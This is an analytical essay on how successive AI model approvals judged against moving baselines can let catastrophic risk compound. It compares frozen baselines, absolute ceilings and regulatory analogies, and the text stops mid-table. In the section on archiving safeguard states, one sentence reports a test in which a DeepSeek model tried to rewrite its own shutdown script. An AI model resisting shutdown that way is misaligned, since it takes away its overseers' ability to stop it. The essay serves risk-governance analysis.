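# Frozen baselines, absolute ceilings and cumulative risk budgets for successive AI approvals

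## How small approved steps add up to a large risk

Companies that build the most capable AI models, called frontier models, release new versions several times a year and must decide each time whether the new model is safe enough to release. Since late 2023, the large developers have published documents describing how they make this decision for the worst dangers, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, attacks on critical computer systems, and AI that acts against its operators' intentions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) surveys these documents. The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

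An approval decision can rest on absolute risk, which is the total risk, or on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds compared with some baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) draws this distinction and lists baselines a developer might pick: what a human can do at the same task, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model.

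A relative test is an approval rule based on marginal risk. A model passes if its risk exceeds that of a named baseline by no more than a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 10%, a model may carry up to 1.10 times the baseline's risk. A moving baseline, such as "our previous model" or "whatever is already on the market", changes as new models are released. A frozen baseline is tied to a stated date or a particular model and stays the same after later approvals.

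### The arithmetic of a moving baseline

Suppose a developer's models start with a 0.10% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and each quarterly release multiplies that chance by 1.10. The developer's approval rule uses the previous release as the baseline and allows a relative increase in risk of up to 10%, so every release passes.

| Release | Yearly chance before | Yearly chance after | Multiple of the start | Result of the test |
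|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100% | 0.110% | 1.1 | pass |
| 5 | 0.146% | 0.161% | 1.6 | pass |
| 10 | 0.236% | 0.259% | 2.6 | pass |
| 15 | 0.380% | 0.418% | 4.2 | pass |
| 20 | 0.612% | 0.673% | 6.7 | pass |

After five years and twenty approvals, the yearly chance has risen from one in 1,000 to roughly one in 150 (0.67%), which is 6.7 times the starting level. In general, with starting risk R and tolerance t per release, the risk after n releases can reach R × (1 + t)ⁿ.

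The twentieth release adds six times as much risk as the first, even though the two steps are the same size under the rule. The first adds 0.01 percentage points to the yearly chance and the twentieth adds 0.06. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that a threshold should state the increase as an amount and not as a percentage, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. If the invented developer instead allowed 0.01 points per release, the yearly chance would rise much more slowly, from 0.10% to 0.30% in twenty releases, but it would still keep growing with no end point.

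Tightening the tolerance gives limited protection, because the developer decides how to divide its work into releases. A single release that raised the risk from 0.10% to 0.67% would fail the 10% test by a wide margin, but the same increase passes if it is split into twenty releases that each raise the risk by no more than 10%. With a tolerance of t, multiplying the risk by a factor F takes ln F / ln(1 + t) releases, rounded up. At a 10% tolerance, that is 25 releases for a tenfold increase and 49 for a hundredfold one. At a 5% tolerance, a tenfold increase takes 48 releases, so a developer that releases twice as often can reach it in about the same time. This can happen without bad faith, since frequent small updates are ordinary practice in software.

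Adding developers has the same effect as releasing more often. If four developers each release a model once a quarter, and each compares its model with the riskiest one on the market, the twenty steps take five quarters instead of five years.

### The premises, and when they fail

Risk creep is the growth of total risk through steps that each pass a relative test. The argument that it can happen needs three premises:

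1. The approver judges each step alone, by the size of that step.
2. The baseline resets. Once a model passes, the approver compares the next model with it.
3. The increases do not cancel. Nothing else brings the risk down by as much as the releases push it up.

If all three hold, a long enough run of approvals can lead to any level of risk. The rule permits this outcome but does not make it inevitable. A developer whose releases each add 1% would be at 1.22 times the starting risk after twenty releases, and the same 10% test would have approved them all.

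Even if the baseline moves with each release, an approver can keep a running total of the increases it has granted and refuse any release that would take the total past a limit. With a total limit of 0.10 percentage points, the invented developer would get seven releases approved, reaching 0.195%, and be refused the eighth. The approver can also keep the baseline fixed. If it always compares releases with the original 0.10%, the first passes at 0.11% and the second fails at 0.121%.

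For AI, the premise most open to dispute is that the increases do not cancel out. Safeguards can improve between releases through better refusal training, misuse monitoring and security around the model. In the invented example, four releases multiply the risk by 1.46 over a year, so safeguards that cut it by about 32% a year would hold it level. Defences outside the developer's control can also improve or get worse. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the real-world threat landscape changes over time, partly for reasons unrelated to AI.

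A moving baseline has an advantage when risk falls. If a new safeguard halves the yearly chance from 0.10% to 0.05%, the moving baseline requires the next release to stay under 0.055%, whereas a baseline frozen at 0.10% would let the risk climb back to 0.11%. A developer whose safeguards steadily improve could therefore use a moving baseline for years without trouble. But the relative test does not require safeguards to improve, so a developer whose safeguards stand still also passes, provided each release adds only a little risk.

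Total risk can also rise by more than the sum of the individual increases. Williams and colleagues point out that two models with slightly different abilities may be more dangerous together than either is alone, and that accident risks, such as harmful health advice, probably grow with the number of people who use a model. A release that is no riskier per conversation than its predecessor could still raise the total risk if it has twice as many users.

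### Who has raised the worry, and how close it is to practice

The Frontier Model Forum's survey uses the term "risk creep" for the significant growth in risk that can build up across several models, even when each model's increase is too small to cross any threshold for an individual model. It adds that one irresponsible developer can shift the baseline for everybody by releasing a risky model. The Forum is the industry's own body and has little reason to exaggerate a weakness in its members' methods, but it doesn't quantify the effect. It also notes that a developer that holds to a fixed standard instead may fall behind rivals with looser ones.

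Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, give the most precise version of this argument for AI. They separate a pre-AI baseline, a world without modern AI systems (for example, one with only 2023-level technology), from a post-AI baseline, which includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The pre-AI baseline is frozen, while the post-AI baseline moves with every developer's releases. They reviewed developers' published policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline was in use. They worry that developers will drift toward post-AI baselines, under which each model may look "incrementally safe" while the risks from AI development as a whole become unacceptable. They recommend that developers state which baseline they use, be more open about what drives risk, and prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time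 it becomes unacceptably high. Only the last recommendation would limit the total risk, because a developer could follow the other two and still go through the sequence in the table.

Other papers have reached the same conclusion. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says it can be useful to compare a new language model with other available models instead of with web search, but warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk, which matches the formula above. For models whose weights anyone can download, it calls a rule that compares each release with the previous one a slippery slope. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists the problem as open, calling it a "boiling frog" dynamic in which absolute risk rises across the whole field without anyone detecting it. These statements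 are not independent, because *Open Problems* takes the point from Alaga and Chen, and Williams and colleagues cite both them and the Forum. They all endorse the same argument, so its strength depends on its premises and not on how many papers agree.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, in mid-2025 Microsoft assessed a model's uplift (how much better people do at a dangerous task with it) over currently available tools, including downloadable models. Meta counted only outcomes that nobody could achieve with existing resources, including other frontier models. Amazon compared with publicly available research and existing tools. These baselines all move, or start to move once "existing tools" includes last year's models. By contrast, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessment of a model before safeguards. Several frameworks also let a developer relax its safeguards if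 a competitor released a similar model with weaker ones.

No developer, however, approved models using only a 10% rule like the one in the invented example. *Open Problems* observes that the frameworks mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer must add stronger safeguards. These thresholds interrupt the series of small steps, but only if the developer does not define the ability relative to what is already available.

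### What marginal risk gets right

Given all this, it may seem odd that anybody uses marginal risk. There are two good reasons.

The increase in risk from a model measures what the approval decision changes. Cyberattacks happened before language models existed, and refusing to release a model would not end them. If a model only repeats what a competent person can find in a library, blocking it adds very little safety. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* therefore recommends that thresholds usually refer to the increase in risk that AI causes when it worsens an existing danger. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the analyst first estimates each step of a harmful scenario without language models, mostly from historical frequencies and past incidents. Experts in the field review these figures, and the analyst then estimates how much the models add.

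The other reason is that differences are easier to estimate than totals. Catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, and Williams and colleagues note that there is not enough evidence to put a firm probability on them. A comparison can still be informative when the probabilities on both sides are uncertain. *MARIA* (2025), a framework for organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system, makes a similar argument. The true error rate of the old process is often unknown, because outcomes arrive late or never, or cost too much to check, so it is more practical to estimate the difference between the two systems.

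Suppose the starting figure of 0.10% in the invented example is badly wrong, and the real one is 0.02% or 0.50%. The ratio between one release and the next could still be correct at 1.10, so the relative test would work as well as before. After twenty releases, though, the yearly chance would be 0.13% in one case and 3.4% in the other, and the test gives no way to tell which.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI system have no ordinary baseline, because they cannot happen without the AI. A 10% tolerance over zero is still zero, so a percentage test for loss of control has to compare the model with an earlier AI model. If that is always the most recent one, the baseline moves with each new model.

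### Ninety-five hip implants

American medical device regulation is a documented, long-running case of approval by comparison. Under a route known as 510(k), a manufacturer can bring a device to market by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, called the predicate. The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device, in a chain going back to devices sold before Congress set up the system in 1976. Congress intended high-risk devices to use this route only for a transitional period before moving to a stricter one, premarket approval. At the end of 2012, that period was still running for 19 types of high-risk device.

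*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the chain behind one of these, the ASR XL, a DePuy hip joint in which metal moves against metal. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study. By 2010 the joint registry for England and Wales had reported that about 13% of patients needed a second operation within five years, more than four times the rate for hip replacements overall. DePuy withdrew the device in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and worldwide in 2010.

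The three researchers traced its ancestry back more than five decades, through 95 devices. The clearance records, which the firm Innolitics republishes, show the most recent links. The 2008 record lists DePuy's earlier ASR cup as a predicate, and the 2005 record for that cup lists three other products as predicates. The chain began with three metal hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. Surgeons had stopped using all three long before 2008 because patients who received them needed repeat surgery much more often than patients with other hips.

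A device descended from three failures passed partly because a reviewer compared it with its immediate predicates and not with the start of the chain. The law also limited which predicates the FDA could reject. *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports the head of the FDA's device centre as saying that the agency had to accept an eligible predicate unless the agency or a court had ordered it off the market. A manufacturer's voluntary recall did not disqualify a predicate. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* cites an estimate that about 4.3% of devices name a recalled predicate.

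The ASR XL was also judged equivalent to earlier devices one feature at a time. Its surface, metal-on-metal joint and head size each resembled something already cleared, but no earlier device had combined all three, and its heads were larger than the ones they resembled. Years later the FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* reported on more than 2,000 failed implants that manufacturers had analysed. Larger heads were among the features associated with more wear and more metal in patients' blood, and the failed parts had worn more than laboratory tests before clearance had predicted. The comparison therefore missed a difference in head size that probably mattered, and the laboratory tests were too gentle to reveal it.

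The chain fits the risk-creep argument in that reviewers judged each device alone and the baseline moved with each clearance. But it is poor evidence that risk rose step by step, because nobody measured the failure rate at each link and the oldest devices already had high rates. The lesson for an approval rule is that repeated comparisons can lose track of the overall level of risk. In this case, nobody knew that level for the whole line of devices until patient registries counted failures directly.

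The FDA ended comparison for these devices with *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval* (2016), an order that required manufacturers to submit evidence that the device itself was safe and effective. According to the FDA, no metal-on-metal total hip replacement is now approved for sale in the United States. But Redberg cautioned in UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) that premarket approval does not always mean that anyone has run a randomised trial.

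### Why better judgement at each step is not enough

A thought experiment by the philosopher Warren Quinn suggests why improving the comparisons, with sharper tests, more careful reviewers and a smaller tolerance, would not solve the problem. Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagines a man who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the details. The device has 1,001 settings, from 0 to 1,000. Neighbouring settings are so close that he cannot feel any difference between them, but the high settings are agony. Once a week he may try out all the settings, and then he must either stay where he is or move up by one. Each move up earns him $10,000, and he can never permanently go back down.

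At every setting, moving up seems to be the reasonable choice, because he gains $10,000 and feels no worse. If he always moves up, he ends up with $10 million and in so much pain that he would give back all the money to escape it. His preferences are circular, because he prefers setting 1 to setting 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000.

The self-torturer matters for approval rules because he makes no mistake at any single step. He may even sample the agony every week before he chooses, and he is right each time that the next setting feels the same as the current one. A better instrument for comparing neighbouring settings would only confirm this. His trouble comes from letting that comparison decide whether he moves to the next setting.

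Philosophers disagree about what he should do instead. Michael Bratman holds that a rational person in his position plans to stop at some setting and keeps to the plan, because abandoning it whenever it becomes inconvenient leads to an outcome he will regret. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman reply that he needs no plan as long as he stops in good time, even though one more step would have been slightly better. Both sides accept that he must eventually turn down a step that looks fine in isolation.

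The case for a plan is stronger for a regulator or a company safety board than for one person. Staff change, each applicant can demand the same treatment as the last, and there is always money to be made from approval. A board that relied on its judgment to stop somewhere would have to refuse one developer a small increase, and its only reason would be the increases it had already granted to others.

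The analogy is imperfect because an ideal test could detect the hypothetical developer's 10% steps, while Quinn's steps are too small to feel. Real evaluations are probably closer to Quinn's case, because a noisy test may not distinguish two successive models even though the first and the twentieth plainly differ. Another difference is that the self-torturer cannot lower his setting, while a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, though not one that people have already downloaded.

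The same problem applies to safeguards. University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026) applies Quinn's puzzle to climate policy. A small rise in one country's aviation taxes puts some people out of work and makes a negligible difference to the climate, so each such measure looks pointless when voters consider it in isolation. A developer that weighs safeguards one at a time can reject them all by the same reasoning, even though together they might have offset the added risk and kept a moving baseline safe.

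Quinn's puzzle also explains why any fixed limit on risk will look arbitrary. The pain does not turn from acceptable to unacceptable at any one setting on the device, and neither does the risk at any one point between 0.10% and 0.67%. If the limit is 0.20%, a developer whose model has a risk of 0.201% can correctly object that nobody could tell it from a model at 0.199%. The same objection applies to every limit, and an approver who gives way to it each time is back to comparing each model with the last.

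## Freezing the baseline at a date

Risk creep depends on a baseline that resets after every approval, and freezing the baseline at a date stops the reset.

Suppose the invented developer's safety board freezes the starting level of 0.10% a year and allows an increase of 50%, which sets the limit at 0.15%. Releases 1 to 4 pass, with release 4 at 0.146%. Release 5 would raise the yearly chance to 0.161%, so the board refuses it. That release and fifteen more after it passed under the moving baseline.

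A model passes only if its risk is at most R × (1 + T), where R is the frozen starting risk and T is the tolerance. This limit does not depend on the number of earlier approvals, so total drift can never exceed one tolerance. With a tolerance of 50%, an approved model's risk is at most 1.5 times the starting risk. Splitting a release into smaller ones gains the developer almost nothing. If its model's risk were 0.146%, it could win approval for a small update that reached 0.150%, but for no increase after that.

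The developer can still release models after that. Release 5 passes if new safeguards cut its risk by 7%. Once the developer is at the limit, each later release that would add 10% needs safeguards that remove 9% of the resulting risk. The frozen baseline makes approval depend on safeguards improving, instead of assuming that they usually do.

### What to freeze

Most developers that freeze a baseline freeze the tools people had at a given date. The second version of OpenAI's framework for severe risks, from April 2025, treats a model as highly capable in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" toward making a known threat. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the blog AI Lab Watch, quotes the comparison as "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". A novice with unlimited access to those tools is better equipped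 than most real novices were in 2021, which makes the model's uplift look smaller.

A named model is easier to keep as a baseline than a set of tools, because a developer that stores the model can run it again on new tests. But the baseline is not frozen if each new system card can name a newer model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) names GPT-5.2 Thinking as its main baseline because no GPT-5.3 Thinking exists. These comparisons help readers interpret test scores and do not replace OpenAI's capability thresholds, but a reader who wanted to know how much the models had changed since 2024 would have to combine several cards.

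A developer can also freeze a rate of progress. OpenAI's highest threshold for AI that improves itself includes sustaining, for several months, leaps between model generations in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar threshold of two years of average 2018–2024 progress in one year. Thresholds like these can warn of a dangerous acceleration, but they don't limit the level of risk. For example, a rule against growth faster than twice the invented developer's 46% a year would never stop that developer.

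In late 2026 OpenAI proposed limits on how far future AI systems may exceed human abilities, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's post. The limits would evolve as confidence in safety improves and human capabilities grow. But AI tools help make the people who use them more capable. Unless the rule measures people without AI, or as they were at a stated date, each generation of models would raise the human reference point for the next.

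### Which date

When risk has been rising, freezing the baseline earlier makes the rule stricter. If the hypothetical developer's board waits a year to freeze it, the baseline is 0.146% and the limit is 0.22%. If the board waits two years, the limit is 0.32%. Each year of delay raises the limit by 46%, yet there is no change in tolerance for anyone to object to.

A baseline set before late 2022 predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November. Novices in 2021 had search engines, textbooks and scientific databases, but almost none had a chatbot that could explain a laboratory protocol. A 2021 baseline therefore counts nearly the whole contribution of language models, while a 2024 baseline leaves out the help they were already giving by then. For AI self-improvement, OpenAI measures the help a model gives its researchers against those researchers' own 2024 level, which already includes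 some AI help because many programmers were using AI assistants that year.

A year is also too imprecise to define the baseline. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so "2023-level technology" could include it or leave it out. Specifying a day, with a written list of what people could use on that day, would remove the ambiguity. Without the list, the developer can decide years later what the baseline contained, at a time when it needs a model to pass.

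### How much tolerance

If growth is g per release, a tolerance of T allows ln(1 + T) / ln(1 + g) releases, rounded down. At 10% growth, a tolerance of 25% allows two releases, 50% allows four and 100% allows seven. Even a generous tolerance would therefore last the invented developer less than two years, after which safeguards would have to offset any further growth. The tolerance must also be wider than the measurement error, or the board will refuse harmless models at random.

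This arithmetic requires a numerical tolerance. The AI Lab Watch commentary points out that OpenAI's biology threshold leaves open whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. For every million novices, that is the difference between 100 people and a million. OpenAI has fixed the baseline date but left the permitted distance from the baseline to judgement, so a board under commercial pressure could stretch the word "meaningful" a long way without changing the baseline.

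The tolerance can be an amount instead of a percentage, and it can differ between dangers. An amount is safer where the starting risk is small or uncertain, and it is the only workable form for loss of control because the baseline there is zero.

### What to archive

A baseline that nobody can reproduce is frozen in name only. Suppose the invented board finds in its third year that its first estimate of 0.10% rested on a test whose questions have since leaked. To repeat the comparison, it would need:

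- the definition of the baseline, with its date, the list of permitted tools and saved copies of the ones likely to change, such as web pages;
- the test tasks, the scoring rules and the raw results, with their margins of error;
- for tests on people, how the researchers recruited them, what training they had, how long they worked and what they were paid;
- for a baseline model, the weights, the software around it, and the prompts and fine-tuning the testers used to draw out its abilities;
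- the assumptions that turned test results into a yearly chance, such as the number of people likely to attempt an attack.

The archive should also record the state of the safeguards. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports a test by Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in China, in which a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's filters and 12% with them. If the baseline had been measured with filters on and a later test run with them off, the measured risk would have more than tripled even though the model hadn't changed.

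Updates can also make an archived result out of date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers retest the affected parts whenever there is a material change in training data, training methods, architecture, tools or the form of release, rather than rely on the earlier assessment. The framework covers models whose weights anyone can download, so testers also need to estimate what a skilled attacker could extract by further training. That estimate will rise for the archived model too as attackers' methods improve. Retesting the archived model requires an archive that holds the model itself, not only its old scores. Even with a good archive, rerunning an old baseline is hard.

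Who keeps the archive matters nearly as much as what it contains. If the developer has the only copy, the people who want a release approved can also revise the baseline it must beat. Giving a sealed copy to an outside evaluator or regulator would remove that temptation but add some security risk, because the archive may contain dangerous test material.

### Clean air: a baseline that belongs to a place

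American law has long handled a version of this problem for air pollution. Some parts of the country have cleaner air than the national standards require. Under those standards alone, each new factory could add a little pollution until the air there was as dirty as the standards allowed. In 1977 Congress added a programme called Prevention of Significant Deterioration to the Clean Air Act, which uses a baseline concentration, a baseline date and a permitted increment.

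The baseline concentration is roughly the pollution in an area when the first large new source applies for a permit. The increment is how much all new sources together may add to that baseline. For nitrogen dioxide, the yearly average may rise by 25 micrograms per cubic metre in ordinary areas and by 2.5 in the large national parks and wilderness areas that the Act protects most. An ordinary area that started at 10 may therefore rise only to 35, even though the national standard is about 100. The national standard still applies, so an area already close to it gets less than the full increment.

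All factories in an area share one baseline. A new plant can use only the increment that earlier plants have left, and if none remains, it must find reductions elsewhere. AI developers' rules have no such shared baseline. If four developers each freeze their own baseline at 0.10%, their combined risk may rise from 0.40% to 0.60% with each using only one tolerance. If a fifth developer then takes its own first model as its baseline, it adds that model's whole risk without using up anyone's allowance, whereas a baseline for the whole field would count that risk.

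Regulators keep records of emissions, work out how these have changed since the baseline date, and use a dispersion model to calculate the effect on the area's pollutant concentration. They mostly do not try to measure the air as it was at that date. When a plant closes or cuts its emissions, some of the increment becomes available again. For AI the equivalent would be a ledger of released models, their users and their safeguards. Calculating risk from that ledger would be the weak step, because no one has a model of catastrophe as dependable as a dispersion model.

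The Act's choice of date has a flaw that an AI rule could copy by accident. Large plants that began construction after a national cut-off date always count against the increment, but smaller sources count only after the first large applicant in the area files a complete permit application. Until then, their growth goes into the baseline, which raises the limit without using any of the increment. A rule that freezes AI risk "when a developer first submits a model" would likewise reward everyone for adding risk before that submission, while a fixed calendar date would not.

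### Which developers freeze, and which do not

| Developer | What it compares a new model with | Does the baseline move? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry | Tools available in 2021 | No |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement | Its own researchers in 2024 | No |
| OpenAI, cyberattacks | "Existing bottlenecks", undated | Yes, as attackers' tools improve |
| Anthropic, as of mid-2025 | A fixed 2023 level, before safeguards | No |
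| Google | People without generative AI | Only as other tools improve |
| Microsoft | Tools now available, including downloadable models | Yes |
| Meta | Existing resources, including other frontier models | Yes |
| Amazon | Public research and existing tools | Yes |

Even OpenAI's framework applies the practice unevenly. A model reaches the high threshold for cyberattacks if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Read literally, this means that once last year's model has removed a bottleneck, this year's model can't reach the threshold by removing the same one. The critical threshold above it needs no baseline. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI judged that its model Astra had reached that level because it could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. An absolute description of an ability also works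 as a fixed anchor, and assessors can apply it without reconstructing the 2021 baseline.

These texts change quickly. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a rewrite was under way, and OpenAI was still applying the existing framework to Astra two weeks later. OpenAI also has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet California and EU rules, which overlaps with the older document. The 2023 date for Anthropic's baseline comes from a survey by the Frontier Model Forum. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluator METR, covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but Anthropic had reached version 3.3 by May 2026. Anyone judging a present-day approval should check the clause in the version in force, because the 2023 date may not have carried over.

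Google's baseline removes a technology from the world and leaves everything else as it is today, rather than freezing the world at a date. A cheaper DNA synthesiser would therefore help the comparison group as well as the group with the model, so Google's test would not attribute that improvement to the model. But the comparison becomes less realistic each year, because fewer and fewer people have skills and reference materials developed without generative AI.

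### Rules that rise with the frontier

Several proposals and policies from the second half of 2026 tie scrutiny to what the best models can do at the time. DeepSeek published a summary of one such policy, covering systemic risk, on 3 December 2026. It grades each model separately on cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation and loss of control. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three tiers. A model weaker than the strongest existing open-weight model (L1) can be released under standard procedures. A model that matches or beats that one but trails the leading closed models (L2) needs extra analysis, mitigation and approval by an ethics committee. If a model matches or beats the leading closed models (L3), DeepSeek can publish its weights only after documenting a safety margin below its red lines,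 the outcomes it treats as unacceptable.

Suppose DeepSeek has a model that is L3 in cyberattacks in January and leaves it unchanged. By June, closed frontier models have improved, and the same model is L2. By December, another company has published stronger weights, and the model is L1. Each drop in level removes some of the conditions for release, although the model is as dangerous as it was in January.

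Still, this is a better rule than a plain comparison with the last release. An L1 model is by definition weaker than something people can already download, so L1 releases cannot raise the maximum capability of open-weight models. Only L2 and L3 releases can do that, and both require DeepSeek to analyse the model against its red lines. DeepSeek uses the moving baseline to set how much checking a model gets and the red lines, if they stay fixed, to decide whether to release it. The policy is still vulnerable to a competitor with looser rules, because nobody can undo its release once people have downloaded the weights.

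It is hard for outsiders to judge how firm DeepSeek's red lines are. ChinaTechNews notes that the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and does not commit to publishing its full safety-margin analyses. However, 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, reports that each risk estimate must record both the model's marginal contribution and its cumulative contribution. Few developers' policies require the cumulative figure, which would reveal creep that the marginal figure would not. DeepSeek sets no limit on it.

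Tse and colleagues, writing for Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI in November 2026, scale scrutiny in a similar way. Open-weight models above the closed frontier get the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. Models level with it get standard tests, and models well below it get a lighter regime. The paper also keeps red lines beneath these tiers and warns of risk creep. To counter this, it proposes that developers periodically review whether cumulative trends have shifted the appropriate threshold. That review could as easily loosen the threshold as tighten it, because the proposal includes no date, quantity or consequence.

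The mathematics of a moving reference is clearest in Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, which adapts bank regulation to AI systems that developers use internally. Banks must hold more capital against riskier assets, and Mehta would have developers hold larger "safety buffers", meaning more testing, audits and restrictions, for riskier systems. The central score is

ECAR = C × A × R

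where C is the effective training compute, A is autonomy and R is reach. A and R run from 0 to 1 relative to the most autonomous and the most widely deployed system in the sector, while C has no such scaling. Take a system with C = 100, A = 0.8 and R = 0.5, for a score of 40. If the sector's leaders double in autonomy and in reach, and the scaling is proportional, A falls to 0.4 and R to 0.25. The score drops to 10, though the system has not changed. For a system that leads on both factors, A and R are always 1 and the score is simply its compute, so growing autonomy leaves no mark unless compute grows with it.

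Mehta regards this re-anchoring as a merit, and argues for moving thresholds in general because developers can time and trim their releases to sit just under a fixed line. The concern is fair, but under a frozen baseline a developer can do no worse than sit just under the line, and a moving line sets no such limit. Mehta also wants buffers to tighten when capability surges and relax on plateaus, partly because a system that sometimes relaxes is more likely to survive changes of government. But a buffer that responds to the rate of change would not treat the invented developer's steady 10% a quarter as a surge. The scheme limits the damage through a separate trigger with a fixed anchor, a dangerous-capability test whose threshold is declared in advance, which can tighten controls at once.

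A moving reference can be sensible for some duties. One security duty in METR's model text for developers, the *Safety Security Framework* (2025), applies only to models that are not inferior to some open-weight model. Guarding weights against theft achieves little if thieves can download something better. It would be a mistake to apply the same reasoning when deciding whether to publish the next, stronger model.

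### Three objections to freezing

Risk can change for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose cheaper laboratory equipment raises the invented developer's yearly chance of catastrophe from 0.10% to 0.14% with no new release. The next release, which would have brought it to 0.11% without that change, now brings it to 0.154% and fails. Whether this is unfair depends on the rule's purpose. If the purpose is to limit the chance of catastrophe, the approver should refuse the release, because the model is more dangerous in the world where people will use it. If it is to hold developers to account for their own contribution, the approver has to separate that contribution from the effect of outside changes.

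The Clean Air Act lets states leave certain pollution increases out of the count, including temporary emissions from construction and pollution from new sources outside the United States. An AI rule could likewise list in advance the outside changes that adjust the baseline and let someone other than the applicant decide whether a change qualifies. The list would have to be short, because a developer could attribute almost any change to outside causes, even advances in laboratory tools that AI helped speed up.

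The world can also become safer after the baseline date. If companies that make DNA to order begin to screen every request, the chance of an attack falls, and a frozen baseline lets the developer add back the risk that others removed. Tse and colleagues would openly allow something like this. In their scheme a threshold depends partly on societal resilience, so the same model can be acceptable in a well-defended society and unacceptable in a poorly defended one. That seems right in principle, but they leave the judgement holistic, and resilience is much easier to assert than to measure. I would therefore want resilience to be a documented adjustment to a frozen number, not a replacement for it.

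A developer that freezes alone may also lose ground without making anyone safer, depending on the danger. If four developers each start at a yearly risk of 0.10% and that risk grows 10% a quarter, their yearly risks add up to about 2.7% after five years. If one of them had stopped at 0.146%, the sum would be about 2.2%, a fifth lower. That reduction is real for dangers that come from a developer's own systems, such as an AI that escapes its operators' control, but it may vanish for misuse, because an attacker turned away by one company can go to the other three.

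Recent events support the objection in part and weaken it in part. According to the summary of its proposal, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in 2026 to work on safety, described the decision as a competitive disadvantage, and concluded that developers need shared rules. But it did pause, and *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed training of its next model from November to January for similar reasons. Leading companies can evidently bear a delay of weeks or months. Nobody has yet shown that one can keep a frozen limit for years while its rivals move ahead. Clauses that let a developer relax its limits once a competitor has done so address the objection, but the baseline is then no longer frozen.

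The last objection, familiar from aviation, is that an old baseline can be too lax. An aircraft maker can add a changed design to an existing type certificate, the official approval of a design, instead of applying for a new one. The Boeing 737 got its certificate in 1967, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) added the 737 MAX to it in 2017. US rules require a significant change to meet current requirements, except for parts the change does not affect or where compliance would be impractical or add little safety. Boeing obtained such an exception from parts of the newer rules on cockpit warnings, so the MAX entered service with an alerting system that a wholly new airliner could not have had.

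Two MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a new flight-control function that relied on a single sensor pushed the nose down, so the old certificate does not explain the crashes by itself. But confusing warnings made the pilots' task harder, and an international panel of regulators that the FAA convened afterwards recommended judging a change by its effect on the whole aircraft. The old baseline was a reasonable standard when it was set, but under it, new designs did not have to reflect what engineers had learned since.

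An AI baseline from 2021 is not lax in quite that way, because there were hardly any chatbots then. The danger is greater when the baseline is a particular model or level of risk. A developer can then let risk rise back to the baseline after better safeguards have lowered it, without anyone having to show that the starting level was acceptable. In the example, nobody ever decided that a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe was acceptable, not even a board that permits a 50% increase on it.

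## Pairing the relative test with an absolute ceiling

An absolute ceiling is a level of total risk that no release may take a developer past, even if it adds only a little risk. Setting a ceiling requires somebody to say how much risk is acceptable, whereas a frozen baseline limits the rise above a starting level that nobody chose.

The two-part rule combines a ceiling with a relative test. A release passes only if its step is small and the resulting total is at or below the ceiling. If r is the risk before the release, r′ the risk after it, t the tolerance and C the ceiling, the conditions are

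r′ ≤ r × (1 + t) and r′ ≤ C

Suppose the invented developer's board goes back to the moving baseline, with its 10% tolerance, and adds a ceiling of 0.30% a year. Four cases can arise:

| Step | Total after the release | Example | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Below the ceiling | Release 11, from 0.259% to 0.285% | Approve |
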